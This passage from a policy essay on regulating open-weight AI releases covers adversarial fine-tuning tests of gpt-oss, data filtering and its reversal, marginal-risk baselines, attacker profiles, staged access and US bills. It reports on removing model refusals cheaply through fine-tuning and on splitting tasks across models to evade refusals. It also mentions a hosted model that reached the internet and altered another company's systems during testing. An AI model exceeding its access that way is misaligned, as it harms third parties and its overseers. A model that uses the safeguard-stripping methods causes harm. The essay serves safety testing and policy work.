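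Legislators responded with AB 1856, which excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. CyberInsider reports that the Senate passed the bill 39–0 on 26 August 2026 and the Assembly agreed 69–0 the next day, sending it to the governor. Slater considers this a good result because companies with the necessary infrastructure can still provide the signal. Colorado took a similar approach.

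The case supports the argument about control, since a functional definition turned out to assume a company with central accounts. But the remedy has two weaknesses as a model for AI law. First, it uses the licence as a proxy for control, so it would exempt a rich company that offers an open-source system and runs accounts for every user, but not a volunteer who gives away a closed system and has no accounts. Second, if a teenager's Linux laptop sends no age signal, an app loses one piece of information, whereas exempting a highly dangerous AI model could have much worse consequences.

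The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, sets different duties for different roles. As Slater summarises it, the Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source products meant for commercial use. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but does not have all of a manufacturer's duties.

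In return, stewards may not put the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity, on the products they support, because they do not have the same obligations as manufacturers, according to a recital in Springlex (2024), an unofficial edition of the Act. This is fairer to users than a simple exemption because the product carries no mark suggesting that someone has met the full set of duties. A law on open-weight models could likewise give developers lighter duties after release but forbid them to advertise a model as continuously monitored when nobody is monitoring the copies.

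A steward mainly helps fix vulnerabilities in software, and most people who run that software want the fixes. The comparison with AI models is limited because the users who most worry AI legislators would refuse a fix. The lighter regime therefore suits faults that harm a model's own users better than it suits deliberate misuse.

### Did the developer choose its own incapacity?

A defender of strict duties could reply that open-weight developers deserve no sympathy because they chose to publish, knowing that they would lose control. Contract law treats a comparable excuse harshly. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company operated five boats, one of them a hired trawler, but received only three fishing licences. It gave the licences to other boats and then argued that it could not use the hired one. The Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held the company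 to its contract because its own choice had caused the problem.

The reply is persuasive about responsibility for the decision to publish, but much less so as a reason to demand impossible acts afterwards. The trawler's owner could still receive the money the contract promised, but fining a developer every month for failing to monitor private computers would not get any of them monitored. The fine might deter the next release, but a legislature that wants to deter releases should say so and decide which ones. The reply also does not apply to someone who passes on a copy of another company's model, because that person never had the power to recall it.

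Supporters of open models start from the opposite principle. Slater argues that obligations should match an actor's "actual knowledge and control", but that openness should not bring a general exemption. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, divides responsibility the same way in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), on the site dri.es. Model developers control training, testing and the decision to release. Companies that build products decide which data and tools a model can use and which actions need human approval. Users answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol each have their own duties.

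Both positions support strict duties before publication. The developer still has complete control over the weights then, so strict duties fit a principle that ties duties to control. They also fit the view that the developer chose its own incapacity, because it makes that choice when it decides to publish. The positions differ over later harm: the chosen-incapacity view could make a developer pay for any damage that it made possible, while Buytaert would look at who could still have prevented it.

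Slater's reference to actual knowledge needs a qualification, because duties limited to known dangers would reward developers for not testing. The law should also cover dangers that a reasonable test before release would have revealed. Developers can meet that duty without any control over copies of the model.

Buytaert concedes that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting a release, since nobody may have meaningful control over a model after publication. He would still let a government block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would. A government could rarely meet his standard of proof without results from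 tests on the unreleased model, so even a rule that strongly favours publication depends on someone having a duty to test first.

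## Testing a model as others could modify it

Until it publishes the weights, a developer can do anything to its model that strangers could do afterwards, and can see the result before anyone else has a copy. A law can use this by requiring the developer to build the dangerous version first and measure it:

> Before releasing a model, a developer must assess the most dangerous version of it that foreseeable users could create with the access they will have.

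This duty does not refer to weights or hosting, but its last six words make it more demanding for an open release. Users of a hosted model can only send it requests, so its developer must try the requests that a determined person would send. If the developer also offers fine-tuning, it must test what customers could achieve through that service while the developer monitors them. People who download a model's weights can leave out the filters, retrain the model and connect it to other software without the developer seeing, so the developer of an open model must try those things as well.

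In an adversarial fine-tuning test, the tester retrains a model for harmful abilities to estimate how dangerous others could make it. Ordinary safety tests can miss these abilities completely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored above the roughly 20% estimated for human experts.

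### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Before the release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the role of such a party. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch.

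OpenAI researchers started with a nearly finished copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained one version by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They trained another version to use a web browser and answer specialist biology questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which a different model had inserted errors. They trained a cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

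They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four evaluations and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. On four other tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. On most of OpenAI's biology evaluations, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before retraining. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Neither o3 nor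 any version of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released the model.

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the cybersecurity failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. If they were right, a developer that makes its models better at long tasks also makes them better at cyberattacks, even without training them for attacks. Open models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so the gpt-oss result is now weak evidence about open models in general.

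There is less evidence on biology. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading closed models, including o3, were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Judging by the three-month lag Raschka measured, the best open models are now more capable overall than o3 was, but a general index does not measure how much a model helps with biology.

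Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found a test of this kind only for gpt-oss. The other nine developers may have tested without reporting it, but a regulator could not have relied on their documents to find out.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

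A developer whose model fails such a test can keep the weights private, or make the model safer and test it again. Making it safer depends on safeguards that last. According to Casper and colleagues, when outside teams attack safeguards added after the main training, even the best give way after several hundred steps of fine-tuning. (In each step, the computer adjusts the weights once after processing a small batch of examples.)

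O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge during training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data for some of them. The strict filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strict filter removed about 8% of documents from the main training stage, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

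The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The computation for ten thousand steps costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the main obstacle. The harmless substitute they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They leave open how good the data would have to be.

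The filter also fails when a user supplies the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a research abstract containing the answer, they did well on questions about biological threats. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied texts. The models may add little in such cases, since anyone able to search for the right paper could read it without their help.

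Later work found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering reduced performance much less, to that of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to harmful fine-tuning than a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

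The October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues is less encouraging. They tested protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting them but about as good at predicting other proteins. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning used less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training.

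Most of the missing protein data is public, so obtaining it is much less of an obstacle than it might be for a filtered language model. The cost of recovering the lost capability rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become substantial for much larger models. However, they measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

Filtering therefore works best for specialised knowledge that is hard to obtain elsewhere. It works less well against general tendencies, such as producing toxic language, and it may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering that removes too little may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

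A law should require a test of what the model can do after a determined person has tried to undo its data filtering with data that such a person could get. It should not treat the filtering as sufficient in itself. The same testing rule would work for any safeguard invented later.

### What a test before release misses

Testers can show that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst version they managed to build, but someone else may build a worse one. Wallace and colleagues did not include previously unknown flaws in real software in their training challenges, nor did they restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. According to Casper and colleagues, research on models that resist modification has concentrated on fine-tuning and neglected other changes, such as merging two models or distilling one into another.

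Attackers can also give an unchanged model better tools or more time to work. Zhang cites research by AISI in which success on cybersecurity tasks rose with the amount of text that models could generate, so earlier tests that let models generate little text probably understated the danger. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag set. That many failures might attract attention on a live system, but not when an attacker is searching for flaws in a private copy of the software.

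Attackers can also combine models. They could send the innocent-looking parts of a task to a stronger closed model and use an open model for the parts the closed one refuses. A test of the open model alone would miss what the two can do together.

The machine-learning professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. Anthropic admitted the same month that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. A duty to prove safety would be impossible to meet, so the law should require reasonable testing and, like the EU's Code of Practice, a safety margin. Developers should have to record the tools, time and data they used in testing, so that others can see which assumptions have gone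 out of date.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Suppose the test shows that a retrained model would give attackers some help. A legislature could use marginal risk to decide whether that is too much:

> No one may irrevocably release a model that materially adds to people's ability to cause serious harm, compared with the models and tools already available.

This rule allows releases that do not increase risk beyond the existing baseline. Wallace and colleagues gave this marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the release they were assessing was irrevocable. But the outcome depends on which models and tools the baseline counts as already available.

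Suppose a regulator considers it material when a model raises a danger score by more than five points. The best public model scores 20, and each new open model scores four points more than the one before.

| Release | Score | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 4, allowed | 4, allowed |
| Second | 28 | 4, allowed | 8, too high |
| Third | 32 | 4, allowed | 12, too high |
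| Fourth | 36 | 4, allowed | 16, too high |

If the regulator compares each model with the previous one, every release passes, although together they raise the score by 16 points. A four-point increase might also go undetected, because some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

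A fixed baseline solves this problem but creates another. Suppose a foreign laboratory has already published a model that scores 36. Under a baseline of 20, a domestic developer could not release one that scores 30, even though keeping it private would protect almost nobody.

The regulator must also decide whether to include closed models in the baseline. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the help attackers might get by jailbreaking the hosted model. On that comparison, an open model that only matches o3 gives attackers no additional help, even though OpenAI could still cut off attackers who use o3. The baseline should therefore consist mainly of help that nobody can withdraw, such as models already public and ordinary reference works.

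The tester should also retrain the older models used for comparison. Wallace and colleagues did not do this, so they underestimated what attackers could do with rival open models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. Zhang also points out that two laboratories may assume different attackers, which would make their estimates of marginal risk impossible to compare.

A legislature could require comparisons with both the latest public models and a baseline that the regulator fixes and can change only by a published decision. A release that adds little beyond the latest models but a lot beyond the fixed baseline would need a review instead of passing automatically. This requirement would not settle who may block the release after that review.

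### How much effort is reasonable

If a law requires "reasonable" testing and says no more, a developer can imagine an attacker who gives up after an afternoon. Zhang would have developers describe the attacker before the test begins, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Time, for example, ranges from less than a day to more than six months. A regulator could publish such profiles and update them, so that the statute would need only a short rule:

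> The tester must use at least the skill, money and time described in the regulator's current attacker profile.

The table uses Zhang's budget levels, with costs in 2026 dollars.

| Attacker's budget | Example involving AI | Example of a real operation |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Undoing the filter in a protein model | The stabbing of a British MP in 2010 |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Heavy paid use of a hosted model | An attempted train bombing in Germany in 2006 |
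| $50,000 to $1 million | Buying a group of chips for fine-tuning | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| $1 million to $10 million | OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss | A year of the Conti ransomware group's operations |
| Over $10 million | Training a leading model from scratch | The sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo |

Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. A test with a $50,000 budget would match the spending of most of those plotters, but not the resources of Aum Shinrikyo or a government. That budget would be more than enough to undo the filters described above, if the tester had the data.

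The profile also affects what the tester should measure. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and can spend months on a plan. This person already knows the subject, so the test should measure how much the model helps with planning and logistics. Another example is a criminal group of five with more money but only a few days. For that group, the tester should check whether the model speeds up research on targets.

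Zhang developed the scheme in a master's project, and a regulator would need to define its levels more precisely, so that two testers could apply them in the same way. For instance, Zhang assigns the microbiology graduate the level for people who can run their own models, even though the graduate has barely used AI beyond consumer products.

Zhang treats changing a model's weights as an expert skill, but a novice can download a version of an open-weight model that an expert has already changed, and 10a Labs found thousands of these. The tester should therefore modify the model as an expert would, even if the attacker profile describes a novice. The novice's limits should apply only to what the attacker does with the modified model.

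Companies currently decide for themselves what kind of attacker to assume. In April 2026, Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. The start-up Magic described someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million for computing. Microsoft used broad terms such as "low-skilled", while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. The open-weight developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little or nothing on the subject.

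### Who should run the test

A developer that tests its own model usually wants it to pass, and its results may be too favourable even if it is honest. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of new defences often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but other teams have found them much weaker. Inventors may mostly try the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence.

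For gpt-oss, OpenAI's staff did the retraining, SecureBio helped with some of the evaluations, and an internal group judged the results. It makes sense for the developer's staff to do the retraining because they know the model and have the tools, but an outsider should choose some of the attacks and check the conclusion. Zhang proposes that independent auditors check whether each test matched the attacker profile, and that a public register record the profile before anyone knows the results, which would stop a developer from picking a weaker attacker after seeing a bad score.

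Without common rules, careful testing by one company does little to restrain other companies. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. They also noted that Meta had published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Outside testing creates security risks, because each copy of unreleased weights that a developer sends to a tester could be stolen. The versions that testers retrain are even more dangerous. OpenAI did not release its retrained versions of gpt-oss, and the law should require every tester to protect or delete such files. Testers also need legal protection. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety research.

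### What small developers can afford

Computing power is often the cheapest part of a basic test. If one fine-tuning run on a 6.9-billion-parameter model costs about $50, the same run on a 70-billion-parameter model should cost about $500, because computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Twenty runs with different settings would cost about $10,000. Many small companies could afford that, but a volunteer project might not be able to.

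Expertise costs much more. For one biology test, OpenAI collected more than 100 laboratory protocols that specialists had used in their own work, kept the best 52, and had 12 biologists with doctorates take the test for comparison. A firm with thirty employees could not do this for every release. A million-dollar attack would also be out of proportion for many developers, since it would add almost a quarter to the cost of a $4.2 million training run.

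The law could therefore adapt the tiered procedure that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. It would start with a cheap standard test in which the tester removes the model's refusals and fine-tunes it on a standard set of specialist data. If the model still scores far below the level of concern, the developer would not have to do anything more.

A public institute could run these tests for small developers and keep the questions and training data in-house. This would save money and avoid giving dangerous datasets to dozens of companies with uneven security. The institute would need enough staff to work quickly, or delays could become an unofficial ban on small developers' releases.

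Most people who modify a public model would not need to test it. If the original developer has already tested the model without its refusals, that test also covers the version a hobbyist makes by removing them. The same is usually true when someone teaches the model a new writing style. But someone who trains the model on a large amount of material about viruses or hacking should have to test the new version, because the original test does not cover that change. So that modifiers can tell whether they need to test, the original developer should publish which abilities it tested and how much effort it used, but not instructions for the attacks.

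## Notice, staged access and permission to release

A developer could publish a model's weights as soon as it finishes testing. Legislators who want to require a step between testing and release can choose from several duties, which the table lists from least to most restrictive.

| Duty | What must happen before publication | Who can prevent publication |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer tells a regulator | Only the developer |
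| Advance access | Selected defenders use the model | Only the developer |
| Hosted trial | The public uses the model on the developer's servers | The developer, or a regulator if the statute allows it |
| Waiting period | A fixed time passes | A regulator or court that acts in time |
| Approval | A regulator agrees | The regulator, even by not answering |

### Notice to a regulator

A duty to give notice could be very short:

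> At least 30 days before irrevocably releasing a covered model, a developer must tell the regulator the planned date and supply its test results.

Even a volunteer project would have the resources to comply with a notice requirement. The regulator could ask questions and warn organisations that might be at risk from the model, but it could not object to the release.

The 30 days matter more than the form of the notice. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that members of the U.S. House of Representatives published in June 2026, would have required a transparency report on a new frontier model's intended uses, risks and safeguards. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the report was due before or at deployment, much as in recent state laws. A same-day report is reasonable for a hosted model because the developer can still change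 the service if a reader finds something alarming. With an open-weight release, the public can download the weights before anyone has read the report.

The AI Act's notice about the computing threshold comes well before release. The provider may still be training the model then, so it may not have final test results or have decided whether to publish the weights. A law for irrevocable releases needs a separate notice once the developer has those results and has made that decision. The regulator should keep this notice confidential, since competitors could learn the developer's plans from it and thieves could learn which weights to look for.

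### Advance access for defenders

Software projects already give defenders time to prepare. When someone privately reports a security flaw in Drupal, its security team keeps the flaw secret until a fix is ready, then publishes both, as Buytaert's essay on dri.es explains. A release law could similarly require a developer to give browser makers, operators of critical infrastructure and security firms access to a model some weeks before the public, so that they could search their own systems for flaws that attackers would soon be able to find. Most of this work could be done through hosted access, without the developer sharing the weights.

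This duty is useful against cyberattacks because defenders can install a fix. It is much less useful against biological weapons, since a month's head start is not enough for a health ministry to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender, and a hospital or small company may be left off the list. Those on the list need a version that will help them. The Next Web reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did the forensic work instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), says commercial models regularly refuse authorised security work, even under contract, and suggests tiered access with real accountability.

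### A hosted trial before publication

In a hosted trial, the developer runs the model as a service for some months and publishes the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but for only twelve days, and it had already promised a publication date.

The public will try things that no tester thought of, so a trial can reveal faults that appear in ordinary use, such as the excessive flattery that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update, or agents that take actions nobody asked for. It is much less likely to reveal what people will do after removing the safeguards, because they cannot remove them during the trial. Someone planning an attack also has a good reason to wait and download the model, because using it then leaves no logs on the developer's servers.

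A developer could make the trial more informative by offering a fine-tuning service and watching what customers build with it. It could also give vetted outsiders a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. Both steps would bring the trial closer to conditions after the weights are published, though the most dangerous users would still stay away.

### What the power to stop is worth

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows why a trial can be worth having. Suppose a model brings benefits of 10 a month for 24 months, in any unit. There is a 10% chance that it also causes harm costing 200 a month, and people discover the harm after three months. If the developer can then withdraw the model, the expected value of release is:

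> 0.9 × 24 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 × (10 − 200) = 216 − 57 = 159

If the developer cannot withdraw it, the harm continues for all 24 months:

> 0.9 × 24 × 10 + 0.1 × 24 × (10 − 200) = 216 − 456 = −240

The model and the risk are the same in both cases, so the whole difference of 399 comes from being able to stop.

A three-month hosted trial recovers that difference if it always reveals the harm. If it reveals the harm with probability *q*, the expected value is −240 + 399*q*, which is positive only when *q* is above about 60%. For harm that requires downloaded weights, *q* is zero. The expected value is then −180 rather than −240, but only because the harm starts three months later, after the trial ends.

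So far the example gives hosted and open-weight models the same benefits, which would leave no reason to publish weights. If an open-weight model is instead worth 15 a month, because people can adapt it and keep their data private, publishing at once is worth −120 and hosting the model permanently is worth 159. Publishing after a trial that always reveals the harm is worth about 254, the best of the three. A trial can therefore be good for openness, provided that publication does follow a good result.

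Better testing can replace a trial. With the original benefits of 10 a month, immediate publication is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 5%. A developer whose tests justify lowering the estimate from 10% to 3% would then not need a trial. But nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, and the severity of the worst harms is as uncertain as their probability.

### When a similar model is already public

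If people can already download a similar model, a new release adds less harm. The next table keeps the 10% chance and the benefit of 10 a month but varies the added harm.

| Added harm a month | Release that can be withdrawn | Irrevocable release | Value of being able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 159 | −240 | 399 |
| 100 | 189 | 0 | 189 |
| 20 | 213 | 192 | 21 |

A long trial is hardly worthwhile when the added harm is only 20. A statute could therefore shorten or drop the trial if the developer shows that an equally dangerous model is already public.

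However, a similar public model also reduces the benefit of a new one. If it cuts the harm from 200 to 20 and the benefit from 10 to 1, every figure shrinks by a factor of ten, and the irrevocable release is worth −24. A developer that discounts the harm because a similar model is already public should also discount the benefits, unless its own model is cheaper or better at something useful.

### A waiting period

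A waiting period keeps the weights private for a fixed time even if the tests and the trial went well:

> A developer may irrevocably release a covered model 60 days after filing its test results, unless a court has ordered it not to.

US merger law works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead if officials do nothing. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information, but they generally have to persuade a court to block the merger.

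If nobody studies the model during the 60-day wait, the public loses two months of benefits and learns nothing. The wait can also hurt defenders. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, and Hugging Face needed it about six weeks later. If Z.ai had filed its test results on the launch date, a 60-day wait would have kept the weights private until 12 August.

The best argument for a short wait before release is that a mistaken delay will end, whereas nobody can reverse a mistaken publication. This argument weakens if officials can keep extending the deadline.

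### The EU's stepwise release of modified organisms

The EU has for decades regulated releases of genetically modified organisms, which are also irrevocable. Directive 2001/18/EC notes that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of their release may be irreversible. It therefore adopts a "step by step" principle, which allows a developer to reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if the earlier steps indicate that it is safe to continue.

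A company developing a genetically modified crop starts in a laboratory or greenhouse, under separate rules on contained use. To plant a field trial, it must submit an environmental risk assessment and get consent from a national authority. To sell the seeds, it needs a second consent, which lasts at most ten years and comes with a monitoring plan. For an AI model, internal testing corresponds to the greenhouse, a hosted trial to the field trial, and publishing the weights to selling the seeds. A hosted trial is safer than a field trial in one respect, because the weights stay on the developer's servers while pollen can drift out of a field.

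The precedent is less encouraging about what triggers these duties. The directive covers organisms whose genetic material someone has altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". It exempts mutagenesis, the practice of causing mutations in an organism's own genes. Plant breeders had long done this by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, then looking for useful changes. Later, gene-editing tools such as CRISPR let them make a chosen mutation directly.

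French farming and environmental groups argued that the exemption did not extend to the new tools. In *Confédération paysanne* (2018), the Court of Justice of the EU agreed. It limited the exemption to techniques with a long safety record, reasoning that the risks of newer ones might resemble those of inserting foreign genes. As a result, a breeder who finds a mutation after irradiating thousands of seeds needs no consent under the directive, but one who makes the same mutation with CRISPR does.

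The Court had reason to look at technique, since a new method may bring unfamiliar risks and let people produce changes much faster. The breeder also knows which technique it used, but an inspector may be unable to tell from the plant. A law that singles out models made by distillation would have the same problem, because a file of weights does not reliably show how its developer made it. In 2023 the European Commission proposed treating many gene-edited plants like conventional ones if breeders could have obtained the same changes by conventional means. This would make the legal trigger depend more on the product's properties.

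The directive also shows how a requirement for consent can become a ban. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507. In 2013 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had failed to act on the application. No authority had found the maize too dangerous, but Pioneer still could not sell it to European farmers.

### Tiers of access

Staged release means widening access in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it published in four sizes between February and November, starting with the smallest. Between releases, it looked for misuse, and it reported no strong evidence of any before publishing the largest version. If it had found misuse, OpenAI could have withheld the remaining versions, but it could not have withdrawn any it had already published.

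Özcan and colleagues propose varying the type of access to a model. Developers would prepare a "staged-release playbook" and grant openness in proportion to the model's demonstrated safety. AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AISI, would develop the risk thresholds and testing methods.

| Type of model | Access |
|---|---|
| Most models | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a safety threshold, but with clear scientific benefit | Credentialed researchers can download the weights |
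| Too risky to hand over | Researchers experiment in a sandbox without receiving the weights |
| Too risky for any form of openness | Possibly none outside the developer |

The table simplifies the scheme, since Özcan and colleagues present sandboxes as a complement to restricted downloads and do not define exact boundaries. They model the restricted downloads on dbGaP and UK Biobank, databases of genetic and health data that are open to researchers who meet certain conditions. They acknowledge that running such a system takes continuing money and staff, and suggest that developers could do more to help people use existing open models instead of always publishing stronger ones.

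Letting credentialed researchers download the weights is still an irrevocable release, as is any download behind an identity check. A sandbox keeps the weights with the developer, so it is the only intermediate step in the scheme that a developer can reliably reverse. But it gives researchers less freedom. For example, a laboratory studying confidential patient records may be unable to send them to the developer's servers.

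Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness. A law based on their scheme would need someone to decide when a model is that dangerous.

### Approval

An approval duty gives this decision to the regulator:

> No one may irrevocably release a covered model until the regulator has approved the release.

If a regulator is too busy to review a release in time, it loses its chance to object under a waiting period, but under an approval duty the developer has to keep waiting, as Pioneer did. Legislators could set a deadline for the regulator's decision, but they would then have to decide whether a missed deadline counts as approval or refusal. Treating it as approval makes the duty close to a waiting period, while treating it as refusal lets the regulator block a release without giving reasons.

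In the United States, the natural regulator is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and much would depend on its staffing. Commenting on a federal plan from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a government check on release binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It suggests that with roughly five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Open-weight releases would make that harder because many more organisations publish models, and a scope test that covers the thirty-person firm would send its model to CAISI too.

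Officials can also abuse an approval duty, for example by delaying a company they dislike or protecting a domestic company from a cheaper rival. Written criteria, reasons for each refusal and quick appeals would reduce that danger, and the US First Amendment may require some of them.

### The federal review in the United States

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which led to a voluntary federal review of advanced models. The government had not published the framework for this review by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered.

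In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says the review apparently excludes these models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far if it also kept open models out of safety reviews.

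MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. During cybersecurity testing, version 1.1, a hosted model, reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should free Meta from testing whether the new version behaves the same way. If anything, the exclusion exempts the version that needs testing more, because Meta could not correct downloaded copies of version 1.2 as it can correct version 1.1.

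Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so a common objection is that testing them is pointless. A better answer to this objection than MacCarthy's is to test the model with its safeguards removed. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, but this understates the difference because the provider of a hosted model can detect and stop some of these attempts.

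MacCarthy also argues that reviews are effective only if the government bans models that fail. He thinks the voluntary review has a substitute for a ban, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other intervention. But a developer outside the review doesn't face that pressure to wait for a result.

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals before it but had enacted none of them. Hashim and colleagues write that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what a developer must do first.

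| Proposal | Before release | Who tests | What it could mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Assess and report risks, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Publishing weights can call for a new risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval | Independent organisations | Publication needs permission |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Evaluators see the model before anyone can download it |

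The FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July as the frontier-oversight part of the longer June draft, and Trahan has since revised it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version set different duties for developers of different sizes. If the risk report is due only on the day of deployment, as in the June draft, a regulator could learn about a dangerous release too late to use its power to block it.

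Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It contains the strongest duty, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The statute should require a separate approval for publishing a model's weights, because publication is irrevocable. Otherwise, a developer could get approval for a hosted service with logging and account checks, then use that approval to publish the weights without those safeguards.

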